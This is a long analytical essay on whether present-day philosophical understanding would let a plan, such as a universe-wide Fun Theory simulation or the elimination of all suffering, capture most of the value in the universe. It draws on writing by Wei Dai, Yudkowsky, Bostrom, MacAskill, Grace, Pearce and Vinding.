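# Whether present-day philosophical understanding is enough to capture most of the value in our universe

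## What is being claimed, and by whom

People who study humanity's very long-term future disagree about how much philosophy that future needs. A civilisation descended from ours might one day spread through billions of galaxies and arrange their matter largely as it chose. How it should arrange that matter depends on questions that observation alone does not settle, such as what is good, who counts morally, and how to decide when the stakes are enormous and the odds unclear. Philosophical understanding is what people know about such questions. One view is that humanity already has enough of it that a plan written today would, if carried out, realise most of the value our universe can hold. This report calls that view the sufficiency claim.

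The wording of this claim comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography and for writing on decision theory and the nature of philosophy, who does not hold the view. Dai (2018) argued in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a June 2018 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, that anyone who wants to make good use of our universe's resources should also ask whether our decisions could influence other universes, much larger or richer than this one. Dai added that influencing them well would take more philosophical skill than looking after our own. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed in the comments that we would miss most of the value in the universe without eventual philosophical maturity, or at least a roughly optimal path of philosophical development. But he did not see why the argument needed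 other universes, since a utilitarian could worry just as much about the best way to organise matter in this one.

Dai answered that not everybody concedes even that much. Some people seem to think there is a good chance that our current understanding is "enough to capture most of the value in this universe". He suggested they might use it to run a universe-wide simulation designed according to Fun Theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of what would keep life worth living in a world without hardship, or to wipe out all suffering. Others may think that we lack the understanding now but will reach it "by default". Dai thought both opinions were less likely to be right if the goal is value from larger or richer universes.

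Dai reported the first opinion without naming anyone who holds it. He mentioned Yudkowsky only as the author of Fun Theory, which does not show that Yudkowsky believes in the plan. Christiano did not defend the opinion either. He thought the case for needing more philosophical competence was already fairly solid, though he admitted that not all effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good, and then do it) accept it. Dai's later writing also points to a need for more philosophical competence, since he warns that protecting the welfare of AI systems may depend on a good understanding of consciousness, which he calls a notoriously hard philosophical problem. The claim that present-day understanding is enough thus entered the discussion without an advocate or an argument, so anyone who wants to assess it must first build the case for it.

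### What "most" means

Saying that a plan would capture most of the value requires a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) propose one in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Extinction has the value 0 and a best feasible future has the value 1. They define extinction as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor replacing it, and a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. A well-informed person would expect only one future in ten thousand to turn out better than that.

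Extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1, and gambles define the values in between. A future F that is better than extinction can be compared with a lottery that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The lottery is better when *p* is close to 1 and F is better when *p* is close to 0, so the two are equally good at some *p* in between. The lottery's value is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so F also has value *p* at that point. For example, if a future has value 0.3, a 31% chance of the best feasible future is preferable to it, even with a 69% chance of extinction.

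"Most" then has its ordinary sense of more than half. A mostly-great future is one with a value above 0.5, meaning that having it for certain is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that there is nothing special about this threshold. Going from 10% to 20% of the available value is as large a gain as going from 45% to 55%, and a plan that scored 0.49 would be a huge achievement, though it would still be a counterexample to the sufficiency claim.

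Not every moral outlook fits on this scale. For any two prospects, one must be better or they must be equally good, and the rankings must also satisfy John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's other axioms of expected utility. The method therefore can't assign numbers for someone who thinks certain outcomes can't be compared. It also fails for someone who thinks no happiness could make up for even a tiny risk of torture, because no *p* would make the lottery and the guarantee equally good for that person. But using the scale doesn't require believing that only consequences matter, since a person can rank all outcomes this way and still believe that some means of reaching the best one are forbidden.

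The standard is easy to underestimate, because a future can be wonderful and still score below 0.5. If great futures are as hard to reach as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to the guarantee of many futures that look truly wonderful, a conclusion they find counterintuitive. A similar distinction came up in response to Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), which maintained that all the plausible ways of coping with unsolved philosophical problems in a world of advanced AI look hard. A commenter, William_S, asked whether to separate a "pretty good future" from an optimal one, since the philosophy needed for the first might be easy and for the second impossible. His example of a pretty good future was one where human-descended beings live happy lives but miss whatever could be gained from other universes.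 Depending on the correct theory of value, such a future might score 0.9 or one in a billion.

"Most" presupposes a finite total, because half of an infinite amount is no smaller than all of it. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that the total is finite unless our present physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. The speed of light restricts economic growth, and the physics of information sets a much higher but still finite limit on value in a broader sense. The opinion that Dai reported was only that there is a "good chance" that present understanding is enough, so the claim involves a probability as well as a share of value. A plan with a 40% chance of scoring 0.6 and a 60% chance of scoring nothing has an expected score of 0.24. Someone could therefore consistently believe that present understanding has a good chance of being enough and still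 think it reckless to act on it before learning more.

### The resources at stake

The title of Dai's essay alludes to *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), which estimates how many potential lives are lost while the universe's resources go unused. Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and assumed it contains about 10^13 stars. With advanced technology, the resources around one star might support 10^42 computing operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. That gives 10^25 simulated minds per star and 10^38 in the supercluster, so each century of delay loses about 10^38 potential human lives, or some 10^29 every second. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives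 per second.

These losses matter most on total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is as good as the sum of the wellbeing in it, because an additional happy life adds as much to the total whether it is the thousandth or the 10^38th. Dai wrote from this view, though he attributed it to the total utilitarian "in me", one of several moral views he gave some weight to. But Bostrom showed that much weaker assumptions than utilitarianism lead to the same conclusion. People who value noble character, relationships or the appreciation of beauty will also reach it, provided that a good life does not count for less because many others exist and that goods do not count for less because they come later. Even these conditions can be relaxed slightly.

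Bostrom's argument does require that the additional lives would be worth living. He regarded this as a weak assumption, and for his purpose it is, but it falls far short of supporting the sufficiency claim. Lives barely worth living are better than empty space, which is reason enough to regret the empty space, but a universe full of them might realise a thousandth of the value that the same matter could have supported. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers this failure. It includes any risk that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and a civilisation that irrevocably committed its galaxies to a mediocre purpose would have done the latter.

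The part of the universe we could affect is far larger than one supercluster. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how much of space anything starting from Earth could ever influence, given that the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Under the standard cosmological model, this affectable universe is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can see, and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. These figures are upper limits. Spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

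Ord also calculates how much we would lose by learning first instead of acting now. About three galaxies slip out of reach every year, or one part in five billion of the total, so a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02%. Ord reckons that a year's wait makes up for its loss if it improves what our civilisation does in each galaxy by one part in five billion. The loss of galaxies therefore gives the person with the 40% plan no reason to hurry, though there may be other reasons, such as the danger that a civilisation which waits will destroy itself in the meantime.

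### Obstacles that are not philosophical

The sufficiency claim is about a plan that somebody carries out, so it excludes many ways the future could go wrong. Perhaps no one will ever build a probe that survives millions of years between galaxies, or the first very powerful AI systems will pursue aims that nobody gave them. These are technical failures, which could happen even if the plan were perfect.

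Political failures fall outside the claim for the same reason. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a scramble in which whoever reaches the resources of space first keeps them, and they note that even people with the right beliefs and motives may lose to a majority, or a powerful minority, that opposes them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a companion essay, calls such things "major blockers". One example is an early event that locks in a bad arrangement, so that later generations cannot produce a mostly-great future however much they want one, even if their moral philosophy is flawless.

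Philosophical and engineering problems are not always easy to separate. If the plan is to prevent all suffering but no one can tell which physical processes suffer, the engineers will be stuck on a philosophical problem. Branches of philosophy other than ethics matter too. Moorhouse and MacAskill's list of single errors that could forfeit most of the value includes adopting the wrong decision theory (the theory of what makes a choice rational), handling infinite value in the wrong way, and failing to take seriously the idea that we live in a simulation.

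### Four meanings of "enough"

On the most demanding reading, "enough" means that we already know the correct theory of value. We would need to have settled, among much else, whether wellbeing consists in conscious experience, in getting what one wants, or also in objective goods such as knowledge and friendship. At present the answer hardly affects practice, because money, health and education serve all three. But a civilisation able to design new kinds of beings should act differently depending on which view is correct. Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* argues that anyone who hopes to write all the answers into an AI beforehand would also have to anticipate every philosophical problem it might meet until the end of the universe.

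Capturing most of the value may not require understanding all of it, though. In another essay, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Dai imagines a man with the usual complex human desires who most wants to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to produce nothing but pleasure. He lives like anybody else while he lacks the means to do this, but if a superintelligent AI inherited his values, the universe would become very simple. Dai suspects that most of our own desires are likewise easy to satisfy once resources are plentiful, and that only a few would keep using more. If so, a planner could be wrong about nearly everything and still succeed by being right about those few. This supports the sufficiency claim, but a mistake about those few desires would also lose the most value.

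A more modest meaning is that we could write a plan that scores well whichever theory is correct. The obvious way is to divide the universe, giving half the galaxies to beings in permanent bliss and half to beings with rich lives of friendship and achievement. If value grows in proportion to resources, and each half is worth next to nothing on the theory that favours the other, the plan scores about 0.5 either way, just short of most of the value. With three rival theories and an equal split, it scores about a third. Hedging therefore succeeds only if one kind of future does well on several theories, or if value levels off long before the resources run out. Moorhouse and MacAskill are pessimistic about the first possibility because they find no safe option, on many of the questions they examine, that most reasonable moral perspectives would regard as great.

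A plan might also score above 0.5 by luck, even if its makers could not have justified it, either because many plans would have scored that high or because they happened to pick one that did. In his reply to William_S, Dai saw a "significant chance that we could just get lucky" and find that a pretty good future takes no great feats of philosophy, for example because influencing larger universes turns out to be impossible or not worth the trouble. But he thought it unwise to rely on this. Luck of this kind would make the sufficiency claim true without giving anyone grounds to assert it in advance.

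Finally, "enough" can mean enough to set up a process of inquiry that would find the answers we lack. Dai once expressed some hope that people already have a minimal set of philosophical abilities with which they could eventually solve any philosophical problem. But this gives up the claim that present understanding is sufficient, since the plan that captures the value would rely on understanding we gain later. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took roughly this position in the discussion of Dai's 2019 essay. He was most optimistic that people would solve the alignment problem and that enough of those overseeing the AI systems would care about the philosophical questions to get them answered, though he called himself very uncertain. Dai has since come to doubt that we know enough even to set up the inquiry. He argues that doing so seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the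 study of how philosophy ought to proceed, that is convincing enough for everyone to end up agreeing with it.

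## A universe-wide simulation built on Fun Theory

Dai's first example of a plan that might already be good enough was a simulation that fills the universe and follows the design rules of Fun Theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, developed the theory in a series of blog posts in December 2008 and January 2009. He wanted to know what would make life worth living for people who no longer face hunger, disease or early death and who have a very long time ahead of them. He complained, in a line quoted in *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story*, that every utopia so far had been, to some degree, "a place where you wouldn't actually want to live". In *Visualizing Utopia*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, declined to offer a specific vision because other people's had struck him as "dull, homogeneous and alien". Yudkowsky thought the difficulty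 of imagining an appealing utopia mattered in practice, because people who cannot imagine a future they would enjoy have less reason to work for one, and critics of life extension often object that a very long life would be boring.

### The main rules

Yudkowsky's *High Challenge* (2008) begins with the prophecy that machines will one day do all the work. People would then be bored, so they would play computer games. But good games are hard, so players would want programs to help them through the difficult parts, and then it would be simpler to make the games easy. Eventually, a player would just stare forever at a screen that announces a win. Yudkowsky concludes that a good future replaces tedious work with better work rather than abolishing effort.

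Over a very long life, people therefore need goals that are good to pursue as well as good to reach. In his terms, we should value the world's whole history (a "4D" state) and not only how things stand at one moment (a "3D" state). Curing cancer is a 3D goal. Anyone who has spent twenty happy years looking for a cure should still accept one from an alien for thirty dollars, because the patients' suffering outweighs the researcher's fun. But the goal disappears once cancer is gone, so it can't keep a galactic civilisation occupied.

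Challenges must also change. *Complex Novelty* (2008) opens with a character from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as a computer program and has his mind set to find woodwork enthralling. He has carved 162,329 table legs. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because the man learned nothing new from the last leg. By contrast, someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time discovers general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second cube is less fun because those ideas are no longer new. Learning is enjoyable, but it leaves fewer new ideas to enjoy, and clever people use them up faster.

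Yudkowsky argues that intelligent beings need not therefore run out of fun first, because a larger mind can enjoy problems that a smaller one can't understand at all. People enjoy the cube, for example, but chimpanzees presumably could not. The number of problems that a brain of size *N* can represent grows like 2^*N*, though most are either trivial or hopeless. Even if the number of enjoyable ones grew only like *N*², doubling a brain's size would quadruple the supply. A mind that kept growing would then outgrow each stage before trying most of the enjoyable problems available to it there.

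Yudkowsky also sees some evidence in the Busy Beaver function that new ideas never run out. The function gives the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (a very simple model of a computer) with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. The maximum is 1 step for one state, 6 for two, 21 for three, 107 for four and 47,176,870 for five. No single program can calculate the function for every number of states, which suggests that larger machines keep behaving in ways that no earlier insight explains. He calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and grants that a reader might not want to spend eternity studying Turing machines.

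*31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses the series into short rules, several of which concern growth. People should become more intelligent fast enough to make sense of their accumulated experience, but not so fast that they can't absorb the new intelligence. Each person's life should keep getting better, partly in surprising ways. People should also become able to do more for themselves. Our hunter-gatherer ancestors whittled their own flutes and played their own music, while the inhabitants of fictional utopias tend to press buttons they don't understand.

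In Fun Theory, people should also plan their own lives, without anyone choreographing them. Yudkowsky suggests that a good world could run on stable rules that are the same for everyone, which the designer's job is to choose well at the start. Inhabitants should also need one another. He advises against supplying artificially perfect romantic partners, because dealing with other minds is one of the richest parts of human life. Communities should be small enough for ordinary people to stand out, as they could in ancestral bands of about 50, instead of having to compete with six billion others.

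The rules also limit how much superior minds should help people. Most people dislike being overshadowed, so vastly superior minds should either stay well out of human affairs or live among people whose emotions have changed enough not to mind. Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) uses the Culture, the rich and moneyless society in Iain M. Banks's novels, as an example of a world that gets this wrong. Merely offering help can do harm, because a challenge feels less real to people who know they could skip it, even if they refuse to. For the same reason, a benevolent AI should sometimes keep quiet about truths that people would enjoy finding for themselves.

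Yudkowsky argues in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) that a much better future should shock us, as the twenty-first century would shock Benjamin Franklin. Franklin might agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky tried inventing such a future for a story by adding every arguably good idea that offended him, such as abolishing textbooks so that people could discover science for themselves. He began to like it, and came to suspect that his earlier, serious proposals had merely suited people who live in constant danger. He warns that most shocking changes are bad, so nobody can design a future by asking what would scare them. Still, this one exercise made him doubt several of his own ideals, which is awkward for anyone who wants to settle the universe's design today.

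### The case for building it

The best argument for the plan is that a planner who doesn't know which theory of value is right could fill every galaxy with Fun Theory worlds instead of dividing the universe between rival theories. Each inhabitant would enjoy life, learn, love real people, get much of what they want and accomplish difficult things. These worlds would therefore do well on theories that list several objective goods, and probably on theories that identify wellbeing with satisfied desires.

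Yudkowsky also arrived at many of the rules by asking why simpler utopias fail. Endless rest would bore an exhausted peasant after two months, however wonderful it sounded at first. Endless hymn-singing appeals mainly to people who think they ought to enjoy it, and perfect safety becomes dull. A world designed to avoid all these faults is more likely to succeed than one built around a single good. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* offers a little evidence that virtual worlds can satisfy some of the rules. It describes an online game in which small groups pursued shared goals, members often took on unfamiliar roles when they had to, and anyone could leave for another group.

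Letting the inhabitants repair their designers' mistakes gives only limited support to the claim that present-day philosophical understanding is enough. A builder might reasonably expect the inhabitants to become wiser than the designers and fix what they got wrong. One commenter in a later LessWrong debate proposed something similar, in which an AI would upload human minds (copy them into computers) and let them construct and search for the societies they want. But if the inhabitants can change everything, including the kinds of minds that exist and how the galaxies are used, most of the value may come from what they learn later. An error in the basic design would be permanent if they could change only their own lives and local customs.

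The case fails on at least one major theory. Suppose that only pleasure has value, and that matter arranged purely to produce pleasure yields a hundred times as much of it as the same matter running active, sociable, puzzle-solving people. The Fun Theory universe would score about 0.01. The hundredfold figure is only an illustration, but people who solve puzzles and keep up friendships must use some of their computing power for things other than pleasure.

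### What the builder would still have to decide

To run the simulation, someone would have to turn advice about good lives into a program that allocates matter. Yudkowsky's posts cover the importance of contact with reality fairly fully. They offer partial guidance on how large minds should be, how long lives should last and how much pain they should contain. They leave open how to tell whether a simulated mind is conscious, how many minds there should be, whether copies count, and whether minds unlike ours could have better lives.

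**Consciousness.** If the simulated people feel nothing, almost every theory of value will count the project as a failure. Yudkowsky agrees that an unconscious process achieves nothing by running an imitation race trillions of times a second, because a race also needs someone to experience it. But knowing that the minds must be conscious doesn't help the builder recognise a conscious mind, and Yudkowsky admits in a later post that consciousness still confuses him to some extent. He also hopes that the powerful AIs in the background can be non-sentient, so the builder would have to avoid making them sentient as well as avoid leaving the simulated people unconscious. A builder who relies on simulated minds will get nothing of value if they aren't conscious. But Bostrom estimates that a star could support 10^15 times as many simulated minds as biological people, so a builder who refuses to use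 simulated minds may forfeit nearly all the possible value if they are conscious.

**Number and size.** Yudkowsky argues that minds should grow, but he doesn't say when it would be better to create another mind instead. In a simple model, this choice can determine most of the value. Suppose a mind using resources *s* has value *s*^*a*. Total resources *R* then support *R*/*s* minds, with a combined value of *R* × *s*^(*a* − 1). If *a* is greater than 1, the builder should make minds as large as possible, and if it is less than 1, as small as possible. Minds a hundred times larger than the minimum yield only a tenth of the available value if *a* = 0.5, as do minds a hundred times smaller than the maximum if *a* = 1.5. Nobody knows what *a* is, or whether value follows such a simple formula.

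Yudkowsky gives more direction on how long lives should be. He favours a loud and frightening future "so long as no one dies permanently", and his account of novelty implies that a growing mind need never run out of things to enjoy. But computing power that keeps an old mind growing can't also run a new one. His remarks about the Rubik's Cube even give a reason to prefer beginners, because only a beginner can enjoy discovering its principles. A builder who followed this reasoning far enough might replace each mind after its first few discoveries, which is surely not what Yudkowsky intended.

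The same thought raises the question of whether a second, identical life adds any value. If two exact copies of a person each solve their first Rubik's Cube, both are delighted and neither is bored. A total utilitarian would count the delight twice, while someone who values variety across the universe might count it once. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky imagines collecting the lessons of every human adventure and deleting the duplicates, but he does this to estimate how much one person could learn. He doesn't say whether a duplicate life adds value to the universe.

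Yudkowsky observes that an unskilled torturer can cause worse pain in thirty seconds than the most skilled lover can create pleasure in thirty minutes. He describes two remedies. One is to make pain proportionate, so that touching a hot stove still leaves a painful blister, but a moment's inattention no longer puts anyone in a wheelchair for life. The other is to abolish pain. He leaves the choice open for real-world proposals and says only that fiction can't abolish pain. For anyone who prioritizes preventing suffering over creating good things, this choice could decide whether the simulation should exist.

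**Contact with reality.** In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether we would plug into an "experience machine" that could make us feel we were writing a great novel or making a friend while we floated in a tank. He thought we would refuse, because we want to do these things, not just feel as if we were doing them. Yudkowsky shares this view. He cares whether the person he loves is a human being or a very realistic, non-sentient chatbot, even if he could never tell the difference.

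Much of this objection doesn't apply to a shared simulation. Its inhabitants can love real people and race against real rivals, and a theorem is as true inside a computer as outside. Discovery and rescue are harder to provide. In *David Udell's Shortform*, Udell objects that making a scientific discovery is hardly pioneering if an AI had to avoid spoiling it, and that the same goes for practical benevolence if someone left the danger in place on request. A reader of *Complex Novelty* made the related point that once people can copy insights from brain to brain, only ideas that are new to everyone will be real discoveries, and the universe may not contain enough natural problems for everyone. Udell suggests that people could still find meaning if their actions made a practical difference to their own part of a future culture. The objection therefore reduces the value of some activities in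 the simulation, but it doesn't show that the whole simulation is a fraud.

Yudkowsky doesn't insist that the future be populated by humans. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and says we might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just these. He rejects a life of passive bliss for the more personal reason that he doesn't want to become "a happy blob". Some of his readers felt differently. One said that endless pleasure didn't horrify him, but an eternity of proving useless theorems did. Another compared humans planning the future around fun to lizards planning it around basking on hot rocks. It's a good comparison, since a lizard's plan might be excellent for lizards and still omit nearly everything we value, and we can't tell from inside our own tastes how much our plan omits.

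### How fragile value is

A list of good things can also fail because it leaves something out. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human morals and "metamorals", the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. He imagines a powerful mind that has nearly all human values but never gets bored. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach.

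Such an intelligent mind would not necessarily notice its mistake, because the efficient policy for most goals is to explore until further searching is no longer worthwhile and then repeat the best option found. Humans want continual novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as a peculiarity of our evolution. A mind without this desire would have no reason to acquire it. He gives two similar examples: a mind that enjoys the feeling of discovery without discovering anything, and one that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience.

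The argument is that value is both complex, meaning that no short description captures it, and fragile, meaning that a small error in the description destroys most of it. Something can be complex without being fragile. A long novel, for example, survives the loss of a few sentences. Yudkowsky accepts that many single errors would do limited damage, and claims only that more than one error would be fatal by itself. One way to model this, which MacAskill considers in *Better Futures* (2025), is to treat value as a product of factors, so that the total is zero if any factor is zero.

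A Fun Theory simulation includes novelty, real achievement and conscious people, so it avoids all three of Yudkowsky's examples. But it could still lack something valuable that nobody thought to write down. Yudkowsky remarks at the end of the 31 laws that he happened not to mention humour. That omission would probably do no harm, because human inhabitants would still make jokes without instructions. A simulation full of people contains their values as well as those its designers listed, which is an advantage over an AI that works from the list alone. This advantage weakens as the inhabitants grow and alter their minds, and it doesn't help with values that humans lack.

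Katja Grace (2019), who runs the research project AI Impacts, questioned the fragility argument in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* She noted that its usual examples involve someone writing down human values and forgetting a whole item, such as consciousness, which is like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces rarely makes such a mistake, and what it learns, though imperfect, is usually good enough. She expected the same of values learned from examples. She also pointed out that an error becomes permanent only if an AI takes over the world suddenly or gains power faster than people can correct it. Even then, she thought, we might recognise the result as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one that thousands of years of careful thought could have produced.

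Grace's argument makes it more likely that an imperfect plan would produce a world we would be delighted to live in, but we can infer much less from it about what share of the possible value that world would contain.

The commenters on her post disagreed mainly about what counts as a small error. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that two futures may be close by an AI's measure but very different to us, and that we don't know how to define the right measure. Rohin Shah replied that machine learning seems good at learning such measures from data. Wentworth doubted that anyone could check whether the system had learned ours. Another commenter proposed finding the image that a classifier scores as most catlike and checking whether it looks like a cat. Simple attempts to optimise an image this way had produced noise. This matters for a universe-wide plan because a system that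 recognises ordinary good lives may still go wrong when it searches for the best possible ones.

Wentworth later sketched a model in which both sides could be right. Near the best possible world, an error of size *d* in one direction reduces value by about ½*kd*², where *k* measures how sharply value falls in that direction. An error where *k* is 100 loses ten thousand times as much value as an equal error where *k* is 0.01. He admitted that the model had many problems, and it applies only to small errors. But it fits Dai's suggestion that a planner need only be right about a few desires. For Fun Theory, a mistake about textbooks probably lies in a direction where *k* is small, while a mistake about consciousness or the size of minds does not.

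*Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'* reports a proof about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent making a series of choices. If the agent must commit to a policy before learning more and is maximally uncertain about its true goal, no policy can guarantee it more than half of the value it could have achieved. Half is also the threshold in the sufficiency claim. People aren't maximally uncertain about what is good, so the proof doesn't refute the claim. But it does mean anyone who promises more than half must rely on definite knowledge of what is valuable, because hedging can't replace that knowledge.

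### What Yudkowsky proposed instead

Yudkowsky used the Fun Theory series to show that a good life has many ingredients, and hence that an AI with carelessly chosen goals would make a nearly worthless universe. He did not offer the theory as a specification for a universe. He addressed the 31 laws to "the would-be author or futurist" and left satisfying them all at once as an exercise for the reader. The summary that accompanies *[SEQ RERUN] 31 Laws of Fun* calls them principles for writing fiction, and some make sense only for stories, such as the advice to give characters something to care about besides an invading dark lord. But Yudkowsky plainly intends many of his remarks about challenge, freedom and pain to apply to real futures, and the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Fun Theory* describes it as a concrete theory of "transhuman values", meaning the values of people who have gone beyond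 present human limits.

Yudkowsky himself proposed building an AI whose goals derive from human values in enough detail to include how people improve those values. In 2004 he had described one such goal, "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and it would act where those wishes agree. The designers could leave it to the AI to work out how large minds should be or whether copies count. Yudkowsky thought that human brains already contain the standard for judging improvements and that an AI could apply it, so he was not claiming that the philosophy of 2009 was enough to choose the universe's contents.

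Dai doubts that they do. In a comment on Grace's post, he said he wasn't entirely convinced by the argument from complexity and fragility and worried more about "ignorance of values". People don't know what their real values are, especially in unfamiliar situations, so designers can't write them down and an AI can't simply learn them. The usual response is to have the AI learn how people would prefer to deliberate about their values, but Dai thinks most of these preferences don't exist yet. He regards working out which kinds of deliberation lead to good outcomes as a large and very hard project in philosophy, social science and engineering. He also fears that the arrival of advanced AI may be humanity's last good chance to get this right, after which any remaining errors would be permanent.

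## The elimination of suffering as a sufficient goal

Dai's other example of a plan that might already be good enough is to eliminate all suffering. This plan seems to avoid the questions that the builder of a Fun Theory universe would have to settle. If only suffering matters, the best possible outcome is its absence, so a planner doesn't have to find the best kind of life or worry about leaving out something else of value.

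People also agree more about what is bad than about what is good. Philosophers who dispute whether friendship has value in itself all accept that burning to death is terrible. Smart (1958) grants that such agreement is an advantage, though his short note *Negative utilitarianism* is the source of the best-known objection to this way of thinking. The case for the plan depends on whether suffering is all that matters and whether we know enough to eliminate it.

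### How much weight suffering gets

Suffering-focused ethics covers all moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering, but these views differ in how they value happiness. Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* sorts the utilitarian versions by this difference. The strictest version counts only suffering. Another also counts happiness, but only when choosing between outcomes with equal suffering, because no amount of happiness can outweigh even the slightest suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) defends a wider family of views, some of them not utilitarian, on which creating something good can never by itself counterbalance suffering elsewhere.

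Other views are less strict. On one, enough happiness can make up for headaches and disappointments, but no amount can make up for torture. On another, suffering counts for more than happiness, so an outcome with happiness *H* and suffering *S* has the value *H* − *wS*, where *w* is greater than 1. If *w* is 10, a world with 50 units of happiness is good overall only if it contains fewer than 5 units of suffering.

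On every view except the strictest, a planner still has to work out what kind of life is best. Anyone who uses a weight needs to know both what *w* is and what happiness consists in. On the tie-breaking view, once nobody suffers, every remaining choice is a tie that the planner has to settle by considering happiness. A planner with billions of galaxies free of suffering would then face all the questions that Fun Theory left open.

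### David Pearce and Magnus Vinding

David Pearce is a British philosopher who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Nick Bostrom in 1998, according to the EA Forum's *David Pearce* entry. He wants to abolish suffering throughout the living world by editing the genes that make it possible. Animals would still need to avoid dangers such as fire, so on his website, HedWeb, he proposes replacing pain with "information-sensitive gradients of well-being". A creature in danger would feel less good, but it wouldn't hurt. Pearce rejects stimulating the brain's reward centres all day because it would produce stagnation along with uniform bliss, and people who lived that way wouldn't want to raise children who did the same.

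A profile on HedWeb describes Pearce as a self-identified negative utilitarian for whom abolishing suffering is the overriding goal and any further bliss is "frosting on the cake". He also stresses that the project is compatible with many different values. This compatibility is probably the best argument that the project needs little philosophy, since people could still pursue their various aims, but without suffering.

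Pearce doesn't claim to know what the best future contains. In *David Pearce on the Long-Term Future of Consciousness* (2008), he predicts that future minds will have kinds of experience nobody can now imagine, and that these will be more intense than ours as a supernova is brighter than a glowworm. He doesn't know whether such minds will live in private virtual worlds, as closely linked individuals, or as one. He grants that the abolitionist project could turn out to be mistaken, but says we will not live to regret it. That may be true, but people might also not regret losing their capacity for something valuable.

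The philosopher Magnus Vinding once believed that happiness and suffering were symmetrical, but later concluded that he had hardly thought about how bad suffering can get. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2020) asks the reader to imagine walking past a house where someone is enduring torture that the reader could safely stop. Hardly anything else would seem as important as stopping it, and Vinding sees no reason why it should matter less when the victim is far away. He also notes that few people would accept a hundred dollars if it meant an hour of torture for somebody else. Most people judge someone far less harshly for refusing to give up a hundred dollars to prevent such an hour, even though the outcome is practically the same. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, he concludes that the interest in avoiding extreme suffering should come first.

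This matters more as the population grows. If 10^32 people existed and 99.999999% of them were extremely happy, the remaining 10^24 people, far more than Earth could ever hold, could still have lives full of extreme suffering. Vinding doubts that anything could justify creating such a future. But he calls the question of how best to reduce suffering difficult and very uncertain, and he insists on cooperation and non-violence.

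### Measuring success when extinction is already perfect

On the scale from extinction to the best feasible future, a future's score is its gain over extinction divided by the largest feasible gain. If extinction ended all suffering, then on the strict view no future could be better, so the largest feasible gain would be zero and the score would be undefined. Socrethics, a website on ethics, similarly concludes that non-existence is the best possible state under a related theory about frustrated preferences, because every life has negative value under that theory.

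The collapse also invalidates comparisons that depend on the scale. In MacAskill's illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future would then be 10% as good as it could be. Removing the risk of extinction would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. On the strict view, preventing extinction gains nothing, and improving the future can at most make it as good as having no future.

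The natural measure of success is instead the share of expected suffering that a plan prevents. If the future would contain *S* units of suffering without the plan and *T* units with it, that share is 1 − *T*/*S*, and "most" means more than half. *S* and *T* should both exclude any suffering that nobody could prevent.

This measure depends on a forecast of what would happen otherwise. A plan that leaves 100 units of suffering scores 0.9 if the future would have held 1,000, but about 0.33 if it would have held 150. So two people who agree about everything the plan would do, and about what is good, could still disagree about whether it was enough.

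### Minds that nobody recognised

A plan to eliminate suffering could fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the future would contain 1,000 units of suffering: 400 in humans and other animals that everybody recognises as sentient, and 600 in simple software processes that everybody regards as tools. If the plan removed all 400, its makers would believe they had ended suffering, but they would have prevented only 40% of it. If they also ran many more of these processes to monitor the world's ecosystems, and this added 500 units, the total would be 1,100, which is more than if they had done nothing.

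Real planners would be uncertain about which minds can suffer, so their answer would depend on the probability they gave to each kind. Suppose that recognised animals will suffer 100 units and that the software will suffer 900 if it can suffer at all. With a 10% chance that it can, expected suffering is 190 units, and a plan that helps only the animals prevents 53% of it. With a 20% chance, expected suffering is 280 units, and the same plan prevents 36%. The plan prevents most of the expected suffering only if the probability is below one in nine, and nobody can currently estimate the probability of software sentience that precisely.

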